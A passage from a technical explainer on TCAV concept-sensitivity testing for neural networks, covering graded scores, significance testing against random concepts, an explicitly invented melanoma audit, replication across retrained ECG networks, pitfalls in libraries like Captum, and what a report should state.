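When the true sensitivities are about as large as the noise ($\omega = \tau$), $\kappa = 0.71$, so a photograph with $t = 2$ should get a score of 0.92. The flat prior gives it 0.98. The flat prior is therefore overconfident in the noisy cases where a graded score is most useful.

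The other setting imitates the average of $s$ runs. Suppose the analyst splits all the pictures, concept and random alike, into $s$ equal batches and trains a CAV on each. The variance of each sensitivity is then $s$ times as large, so the expected vote is $\Phi(\mu/(\sqrt{s}\,\tau))$. The expected graded vote from one CAV trained on everything is

$$E[\Phi(\kappa t)] = \Phi\left(\frac{\kappa}{\sqrt{1+\kappa^2}} \cdot \frac{\mu}{\tau}\right)$$

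The two agree for every $\mu$ when $\kappa/\sqrt{1+\kappa^2} = 1/\sqrt{s}$, or equivalently $\kappa = 1/\sqrt{s-1}$. For five runs, $\kappa$ is 1/2, and photograph B gets $\Phi(0.2) = 0.58$. For two runs, $\kappa$ is 1, so the probability setting has the same mean as a two-run average.

Given the CAV trained on all the pictures, the CAV of any one batch is normally distributed around it, with $s - 1$ times the full CAV's covariance. The chance that a batch gives photograph $i$ a positive sensitivity is therefore exactly $\Phi(t_i/\sqrt{s-1})$. So the graded score is the multi-run score averaged over random splits, and it requires training only one CAV.

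The number $s$ describes how finely the analyst would have divided a fixed collection of pictures, not how many runs with fresh random sets the analyst would have done. If an analyst mistakenly entered the "typically 500" runs of Kim and colleagues as $s$, $\kappa$ would be about 0.045, and a photograph with $t = 2$ would get a vote of 0.54 instead of the 0.98 it gets with $\kappa = 1$. Because the same data can produce either vote, a graded score means little unless the analyst reports $\kappa$. An analyst who picks $\kappa$ after seeing the scores can also make a concept look decisive or neutral.

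### Less variance, but not always by much

A neutral photograph, whose true sensitivity is zero, is the hardest case for the ordinary count because its vote is equally likely to be yes or no. The second column of the table gives the variance of each kind of vote for such a photograph. The third gives the variance of the class score for a large class of neutral photographs, assuming a correlation of 0.5 between the noise in any two photographs' measured sensitivities. The 0.5 is invented, but some correlation is inevitable because all the photographs share one CAV.

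| Score | One neutral photograph | Large neutral class |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary vote, one CAV | 1/4 = 0.250 | 0.083 |
| Average of five runs | 1/20 = 0.050 | 0.017 |
| Graded, κ = 1 | 1/12 = 0.083 | 0.040 |
| Graded, κ = 1/2 | 0.032 | 0.016 |

The figure of 1/12 has a simple origin. For a neutral photograph, $t$ follows a standard normal distribution, so $\Phi(t)$ is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, and such a quantity has a variance of 1/12. In general the variance for one neutral photograph is

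$$\frac{1}{2\pi}\arcsin\left(\frac{\kappa^2}{1+\kappa^2}\right)$$

Adding examples while keeping $\kappa$ and the number of runs fixed doesn't reduce any of these variances. More examples reduce the noise in the sensitivity, but $\tau$ falls in proportion, so $t$ has the same distribution with 40 examples as with 40,000. With the first version's logistic curve and a fixed $\alpha$, a neutral photograph's vote did settle at 0.5 as the noise fell, but the value of $\alpha$ depended on the arbitrary units of the sensitivity.

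For one neutral photograph, setting $\kappa = 1/2$ gives about a third less variance than the five-run average it imitates. The first version of *α-TCAV* put the reduction at about half, using an approximation that understates the variance when the curve is gentle. The revised version uses an exact formula. *α-TCAV* also proves that the mean-matching score never has a larger variance than the multi-run score, for a single input or for a whole class. But the two variances can be close. In the table's large class, the reduction shrinks from 36% to about 4%, because averaging over many photographs already removes much of the randomness that the graded vote would remove.

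In a saturated layer, every photograph has the same sensitivity, so averaging over photographs doesn't reduce the variance. The class score has the variance shown in the second column, however large the class is.

A small variance isn't enough to recommend a score, since a score that is always 0.5 has none. A better measure is the expected squared error against the right answer, which is 1 for a photograph with a positive true sensitivity. These values follow from the same normal model:

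| Score | $\mu = 0.5\tau$ | $\mu = \tau$ | $\mu = 2\tau$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary vote, one CAV | 0.309 | 0.159 | 0.023 |
| Average of five runs | 0.218 | 0.151 | 0.065 |
| Graded, κ = 1 | 0.206 | 0.113 | 0.023 |
| Graded, κ = 1/2 | 0.200 | 0.134 | 0.050 |

The five-run average is less accurate than $\kappa = 1/2$ throughout, as expected from the theory. Of the two graded scores, $\kappa = 1$ is the better default. It is slightly less accurate when the signal is very weak, but clearly more accurate when the signal is at least as large as the noise. For very clear signals, the ordinary vote is the most accurate, because any smoothing moves a correct vote of 1 towards 0.5.

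### The bird experiment

*α-TCAV* tests these ideas on CUB, a collection of labelled bird photographs. The 250 redraws per setting are enough to measure the variance of a roughly normal score to within about 9%, so a one-third reduction in variance would be visible even for one attribute and one class. In the smallest setting, which has 40 examples, splitting them into five batches leaves only eight for each CAV.

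The graded score reduced the variance, as averaging over batches did, so each reported number changes less when someone repeats the analysis. The ranking of the concepts hardly changed, and an analyst who only wants to know which concepts matter most to a class would usually have reached the same order with the yes-or-no count.

The researchers also judged the votes by their Brier score, the average squared difference between a stated probability and an outcome of 0 or 1. The squared errors in the table above are expected Brier scores for a photograph whose true sensitivity is known. Nobody knows the true sensitivities for real birds, so the outcomes have to come from a reference direction, either the one from all birds pooled or the one balanced by species.

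The choice of reference matters because the two can disagree about the sign of a sensitivity. A CAV trained on pooled examples converges on the pooled direction, so votes that predict that direction's signs very well can still be wrong about the balanced one. A low Brier score is therefore evidence that the method has measured its noise properly, but it doesn't show that the direction isolates the attribute, and smoothing the votes can't correct for a mixed concept set.

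### Small effects still reach 1

The graded vote depends on the size of the sensitivity only relative to the noise. Suppose the true sensitivity to "grassy" is tiny, a hundredth of the noise in an estimate from one example. If the measured sensitivity equals the true one and $\kappa = 1$, the vote rises from 0.54 with 100 examples to 0.84 with 10,000 and 0.999 with 90,000, even though the network and the effect of grass on the zebra logit stay the same. With enough data, any non-zero sensitivity again gets a vote near 0 or 1, and "grassy" can again outrank a concept with a far larger effect on most of the class.

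This also limits comparisons between concepts. If "striped" has 400 pictures and "dusty" has 40, the votes for "dusty" will be closer to 0.5 even if the two concepts have equally strong effects. To compare effect sizes, an analyst still needs the mean sensitivity or a similar measure, because the graded score is best read as a measure of how certain the signs are.

### Meaningless concepts

A graded score can't replace the test against meaningless concepts. In a saturated layer, every photograph has the same $t$, so with $\kappa = 1$ the class score of a random concept is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and one random concept in ten scores above 0.9. In other layers, the values of $t$ are only partly correlated and random concepts score closer to 0.5, but how much closer depends on the network.

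As with the ordinary score, the remedy is to rank the concept among random concepts that have gone through the same procedure. The graded score helps here because its values almost never tie, so 19 random concepts can be enough even in a saturated layer, where ordinary single-run scores never reach significance.

An analyst can easily underestimate $\tau$ by treating the concept pictures as fixed, as Wenkmann and Garreau do. With 50 concept pictures and 300 random ones that vary equally, the random pictures account for only a seventh of the variance, so ignoring the variance from the concept pictures makes $\tau$ too small by a factor of $\sqrt{7}$, or 2.6. A photograph's vote for a random concept would then be above 0.975 or below 0.025 about 46% of the time instead of 5%. Estimating $\tau$ from the spread of sensitivities over repeated runs with one concept set also leaves out the variance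 from the concept pictures.

Cutting several patches from each photograph causes a similar error. With 50 patches from ten photographs, the concept set's contribution to the standard error can be up to $\sqrt{5}$ times as large as the formula gives.

Putting graded scores into the original t-test doesn't help either. If the layer is saturated, the concept and random sets are the same size, and the random concept stays the same over ten runs, graded scores with $\kappa = 1/2$ would differ significantly from 0.5 about half the time. The ordinary scores did so 36% of the time in the same situation. The graded scores reveal small but consistent differences that the ordinary votes hide, and in this case those differences come from the choice of random pictures.

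### When the noise isn't normal or known

The guarantees in *α-TCAV* assume that the CAV's noise is normal and that the analyst knows its covariance. For a difference of means, normality is a reasonable assumption with a few dozen pictures, because averages tend towards a normal distribution. Estimating the covariance makes a single vote only slightly less accurate. With 20 pictures in each set, allowing for the uncertainty in $\tau$ would lower the vote for $t = 2$ from 0.977 to about 0.974. But the proof that the graded score has no more variance than the multi-run score assumes the true covariance, and *α-TCAV* notes that the result may not hold exactly with an estimate.

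Other kinds of CAV are harder to handle. Wenkmann and Garreau proved that sensitivities from logistic regression become normal as the number of random pictures grows, but they held the concept set fixed, so their variance formula leaves out the noise from the concept pictures. They report that the variance of SVM directions also falls roughly as $1/N$. However, they found that the size of the noise depends on the layer and the implementation, so the analyst has to estimate $\tau$ separately for each set-up.

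An analyst who uses an SVM could instead retrain the CAV about a hundred times, redrawing both sets of pictures with replacement each time, and take the standard deviation of each photograph's sensitivity. Every retrained CAV must have the same scale, for example a length of 1, or differences in length would count as noise. Retraining gives up the method's main practical advantage, which is that it needs only one CAV.

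## Running, reporting and auditing a TCAV test

Suppose a hospital uses a neural network that outputs one logit, for melanoma, for each photograph of a skin lesion. An analyst wants to know whether the logit responds to each of four concepts. "Pigment network" (a mesh of brown lines) and "blue-whitish veil" are medical features, while "hair" and "ruler" shouldn't affect a diagnosis. The study and all its numbers are invented.

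### From plan to verdict

The analyst writes down four decisions before computing any scores:

1. The class inputs are 200 photographs of melanomas that the network didn't see in training.
2. The tests use one middle layer and one later layer. Both have non-linear steps after them, and the gradients differ between photographs.
3. Four concepts in two layers make a family of eight tests. The analyst will name a concept only if it passes in both layers with the same sign. The larger of its two p-values therefore counts, and Holm's correction covers the four concepts.
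4. An average change of less than 0.25 logits is negligible. That is a tenth of the logit's standard deviation across the melanomas.

Each concept has 70 labelled photographs from 70 patients. Fifty of them are used to train ten CAVs by difference of means, one against each of ten random sets of 200 lesions. The other 20 are held out to test whether each CAV can separate photographs it wasn't trained on. Rahman and colleagues held out a quarter of each set for this check, and Captum holds out a third by default.

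The analyst requires each concept's classifier to get at least 27 of 40 held-out photographs right (20 concept and 20 random), which guessing would do only about 2% of the time. A concept that falls short gets no TCAV score but still counts as one of the four. Withholding the score can't add false positives, because a concept without a score can't be significant. Here all four pass, and "hair" does best with 38 out of 40. This shows that the layer contains information about hair, but not that the melanoma logit responds to it.

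To build the reference distribution, the analyst trains CAVs for 399 random concepts of 50 photographs each, using the same layers and random sets. This takes 19,950 photographs and 7,980 CAVs. The smallest possible p-value is 1/400, or 0.0025, which is below Holm's strictest threshold of 0.0125.

To measure the size of each effect, the analyst first finds the distance along the CAV between the average concept photograph and the average random one. The mean sensitivity multiplied by this distance is the predicted change in the logit for a step of that length. For "pigment network" in the later layer, the predicted change is 0.20 × 6 = 1.2 logits. The analyst then shifts the layer's activations by that step and runs the rest of the network to get the actual change.

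| Concept | Multi-run scores, middle and later layer | p, t-test against 0.5 | p, random concepts | p after Holm | Predicted change | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pigment network | 0.91, 0.95 | below 10⁻⁹ | 0.0025 | 0.01 | +1.20 | +1.35 |
| ruler | 0.93, 0.90 | below 10⁻⁹ | 0.0025 | 0.01 | +0.02 | +0.02 |
| blue-whitish veil | 0.08, 0.11 | below 10⁻⁹ | 0.005 | 0.01 | −0.25 | +0.90 |
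| hair | 0.62, 0.60 | 0.00002 | 0.41 | 0.41 | +0.08 | +0.07 |

Each p-value is the larger of the two layers' p-values. The changes are in logits and are for the later layer. The t-tests assume a standard deviation of 0.04 across the ten runs.

"Pigment network" passes, so the analyst can report that a step along its CAV in either layer raises this model's melanoma logit, by about 1.35 in the later layer. None of the 399 random concepts had as extreme a score in either layer.

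"Ruler" is just as significant, but its effect of 0.02 logits would only move a melanoma probability from 50% to 50.5%. The analyst can report that the effect is consistent but too small to matter at this step size.

For "blue-whitish veil", the derivative and the full step have opposite signs. The analyst can report that the logit responds to this direction, but not that a veil counts against melanoma. It would also be premature to claim that a veil counts in favour, because the plan included no test of the full step, so the +0.90 has no p-value. Testing the model on photographs edited to add or remove a veil could resolve this.

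"Hair" would have been significant under the t-test, but in one of the layers about 41% of random concepts score at least as far from 0.5 as it does. The analyst therefore has no evidence that "hair" differs from a meaningless concept, though the network may still use hair.

The labelled photographs may all have come from one clinic, and the CAVs may reflect that clinic's camera. As a negative control, the analyst tests 50 photographs from the same clinic that show none of the four features. They score 0.57 and 0.46 in the two layers, with p-values of 0.56 and 0.74. The smaller p-value matters for a control, because a pass in either layer would be a warning. If the control had passed, the analyst would have needed to repeat the study with random photographs from that clinic.

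### The same concept in five trained networks

The result for "pigment network" applies to one trained network. *Can We Trust Concept Based ECG Explanations*, the study of heart recordings, provides the best evidence that retraining can change such a result. The study cut 84 day-long recordings into 10-second windows and trained a small network to detect atrial fibrillation (AF). It tested three concepts at three depths in the network, making nine combinations. The concepts were irregular timing between beats, ectopic (abnormal) beats, and distance to a change of rhythm.

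The researchers did 200 runs for each combination. In each run, they sampled up to 300 windows with the concept and 300 without it, trained a CAV on these windows, and trained a second CAV on randomly labelled windows. They then compared the two groups of scores with a permutation test and applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction across the nine combinations.

This permutation test shuffles the finished scores, not the window labels, so it compares two averages, as Welch's t-test does. With a hypothetical standard deviation of 0.2 in each group's scores, a difference of only 0.04 between the averages would be significant. In the first network, eight of the nine combinations were significant.

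Irregular timing helps define AF, so a CAV for irregular timing might just separate AF from other rhythms. To check, the researchers rebuilt every CAV from windows without AF. Six of the nine results stayed the same, one changed direction, one lost significance and one gained it.

They then trained four more copies of the network, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the training batches. A combination replicated if it was significant in the same direction in all five networks. It counted as a reversal if it was significant in the original network and significant in the opposite direction in at least one other. All other combinations were classed as inconclusive.

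| Concept | Depth | Networks significantly positive | Networks significantly negative | Not significant | Study's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular timing | early | 5 | 0 | 0 | replicated |
| Irregular timing | middle | 2 | 2 | 1 | reversal |
| Irregular timing | final | 3 | 0 | 2 | inconclusive |
| Ectopic beats | early | 5 | 0 | 0 | replicated |
| Ectopic beats | middle | 3 | 2 | 0 | reversal |
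| Ectopic beats | final | 4 | 0 | 1 | inconclusive |
| Distance to rhythm change | early | 2 | 3 | 0 | reversal |
| Distance to rhythm change | middle | 0 | 4 | 1 | replicated |
| Distance to rhythm change | final | 2 | 2 | 1 | reversal |

One of the three replications, distance to rhythm change at the middle depth, doesn't meet the study's own criterion. It wasn't significant in the original network, so it should count as inconclusive, although its sign was the same in all five networks. The two combinations that clearly replicated are both at the early depth.

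Distance to rhythm change at the final depth is the most worrying case. The original network gave a negative result with p below 0.001, both before and after the check for AF, but two of the other networks gave a significant positive result. Someone who tested only the original network would not have seen this conflict.

The criteria are lopsided, since a reversal needs only one network to disagree while replication needs all five to agree. This made little difference here, because at least two networks disagreed in every reversal. The missing scores are a bigger problem. The comparison of networks includes only directions and significance, so a reader can't tell whether a reversal went from 0.9 to 0.1 or from 0.52 to 0.48. With 200 runs, even 0.52 and 0.48 could both be significant.

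The study covers one architecture, one dataset and five trainings. Its researchers say it shows that directions can be unstable, but not how often they are. All five trainings also used the same patients, so the study doesn't show how the results would differ with other patients.

For a claim about an architecture, each trained network counts as one observation. If each network's sign were a coin toss, all $n$ would agree with probability

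$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^n$$

If five networks all agree on the sign, a two-sided sign test gives a p-value of 6%, so the result can't reach the 5% level. If six networks all agree, the p-value is 3%. With a Bonferroni correction for nine combinations, the analyst would need at least nine networks.

### What published details let a reader judge

Readers rarely have the code or the scores of a study, but the description of its runs can reveal a lot.

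In their TCAV analysis of melanoma classifiers, Rahman and colleagues drew a new concept set and a new random set for each of 20 runs, which is better than reusing one concept set. For two of their three types of concept set, they drew 100 images from a pool of 452 or 410, so just under a quarter of the variance from the concept images was common to all runs.

Their reference scores are the weak point. All 20 came from comparing one fixed random set with other random sets, so any peculiarity of that set shifts the whole reference average. If we use the invented spreads from the t-test illustration, 0.2 between random concepts and 0.1 between runs, and ignore the overlap between concept sets, Welch's test would pass about 59% of meaningless concepts. Drawing a new set for every reference run would reduce that to about 5%. The fixed set doesn't affect the order of concepts compared with the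 same reference, or the part of their pass rule that depends on that order.

In their study of gastrointestinal images, Storås and colleagues made 20 pairs of positive and negative example sets for each concept, with 45 images per set. They inspected the images by hand and balanced the two concepts, so that 20 images on each side of the "polyp" comparison showed instruments. This largely rules out instruments as the explanation for the "polyp" CAV. Each pair also used new images, so one unusual set is less likely to explain the identical scores in all 20 runs. However, the images came from three collections, and a difference in style between collections could still produce a consistent score if the positive and negative sets drew on them unequally.

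Sometimes a paper's description of its test contains two different null hypotheses. *Concept-Based Explainability for an EEG Transformer Model* (Madsen, Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues, 2023) states the null hypothesis that the TCAV score is 0.5, but its test compares a concept's scores with those of random examples. The paper uses a Mann–Whitney test, which works on ranks, because the scores clearly weren't normally distributed. Using ranks avoids the need for normality, but it doesn't make repeated runs of one concept independent.

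The same study included a positive control, which is worth copying. The researchers used recordings of left-fist movement as a concept for the class "left fist movement". The scores for this concept were significantly positive, as they should be, and the scores for right-fist movement were significantly negative. If a test can't detect such an obvious concept, a non-significant result for a subtler one means little.

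### What software leaves to the user

Captum's main TCAV function returns scores but no p-values. Users who want a test may copy the one in Captum's tutorial *Show cases Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) on Imagenet Dataset*. The tutorial pairs "striped" with four random sets in three layers. It uses a t-test, with no correction, to compare the four "striped" scores with the random sets' four scores from the same pairs.

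Those random scores contain no new information. For a pair of concepts, Captum uses one set of classifier weights with opposite signs, so a photograph that counts for "striped" can't count for the random set. The tutorial's own output shows this, with 0.98 next to 0.02. Barring sensitivities of exactly zero, each random score is 1 minus the "striped" score, and for $n$ pairs the t statistic becomes

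$$t = \frac{\bar{T} - (1 - \bar{T})}{s\sqrt{2/n}} = \sqrt{2}\,\cdot\,\frac{\bar{T} - 0.5}{s/\sqrt{n}}$$

This is the old test against 0.5 with the statistic inflated by 41%. The critical value also falls from 3.18 to 2.45, because the calculation counts four scores as eight. If the four scores were normally distributed with mean 0.5, the test would give a significant result 18% of the time instead of 5%. Captum's *TCAV NLP*, a tutorial on film reviews, makes the same comparison with five pairs and three class inputs, so every score is 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1.

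Saved CAVs can also undermine replication. Captum saves each CAV under the network's name, the layer and the concepts' identifiers, and loads it when the same combination recurs. If an analyst retrains the network but keeps the default name, Captum loads the old network's CAVs. Similarly, if the analyst changes the pictures but keeps the identifier, Captum loads the CAV trained on the old pictures. Using a new name for every network and a new identifier for every set of pictures prevents both errors.

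PyTorch Concepts' *torch_concepts.nn.functional.tcav_score* also returns only the score and leaves the significance test to an example script. Its documentation adds that the official TCAV code doesn't differentiate the logit. It differentiates the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the class probability. With the sign reversed so that positive still means "more like the class", the gradient is

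$$\nabla \log P_k = \nabla h_k - \sum_j P_j \nabla h_j$$

If a concept raises every class's logit equally, its sensitivity is positive under the logit definition but zero under the official code's definition. Because the probabilities $P_j$ differ between photographs, the official code's scores can fall between 0 and 1 when there are three or more classes, even in a layer where logit-based scores can only be 0 or 1. Two packages that use different definitions can therefore give different scores for the same CAV and photographs.

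Xplique, another library, takes one finished CAV and returns one score. LIT, a Google tool with a graphical interface, provides more help. Its tutorial, *Performing Global Model Analysis with TCAV*, explains that LIT marks results that aren't significant and shows the score of random examples as a reference point. But the tutorial also recommends the layer closest to the prediction, where saturation is most likely, and says that a score further from the reference point means a greater influence.

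### What a report must state

A reader can interpret a TCAV p-value only if the report gives:

- the null hypothesis, and how the analyst produced the reference distribution
- what changed between runs (concept pictures, random pictures or both) and what stayed fixed
- the number and source of the pictures in each set, and whether several came from one patient or photograph
- the number of class inputs, the layers, and whether any non-linear step follows them
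- every test in the family, including abandoned ones, and the correction
- the score and spread for each test, next to those of random concepts
- the size of the effect in logits, for a stated step
- the CAV's accuracy on held-out pictures, and the results of any controls
- the number of trained networks, with the scores from each
- the software, the type of CAV, and whether the code differentiates the logit or the loss
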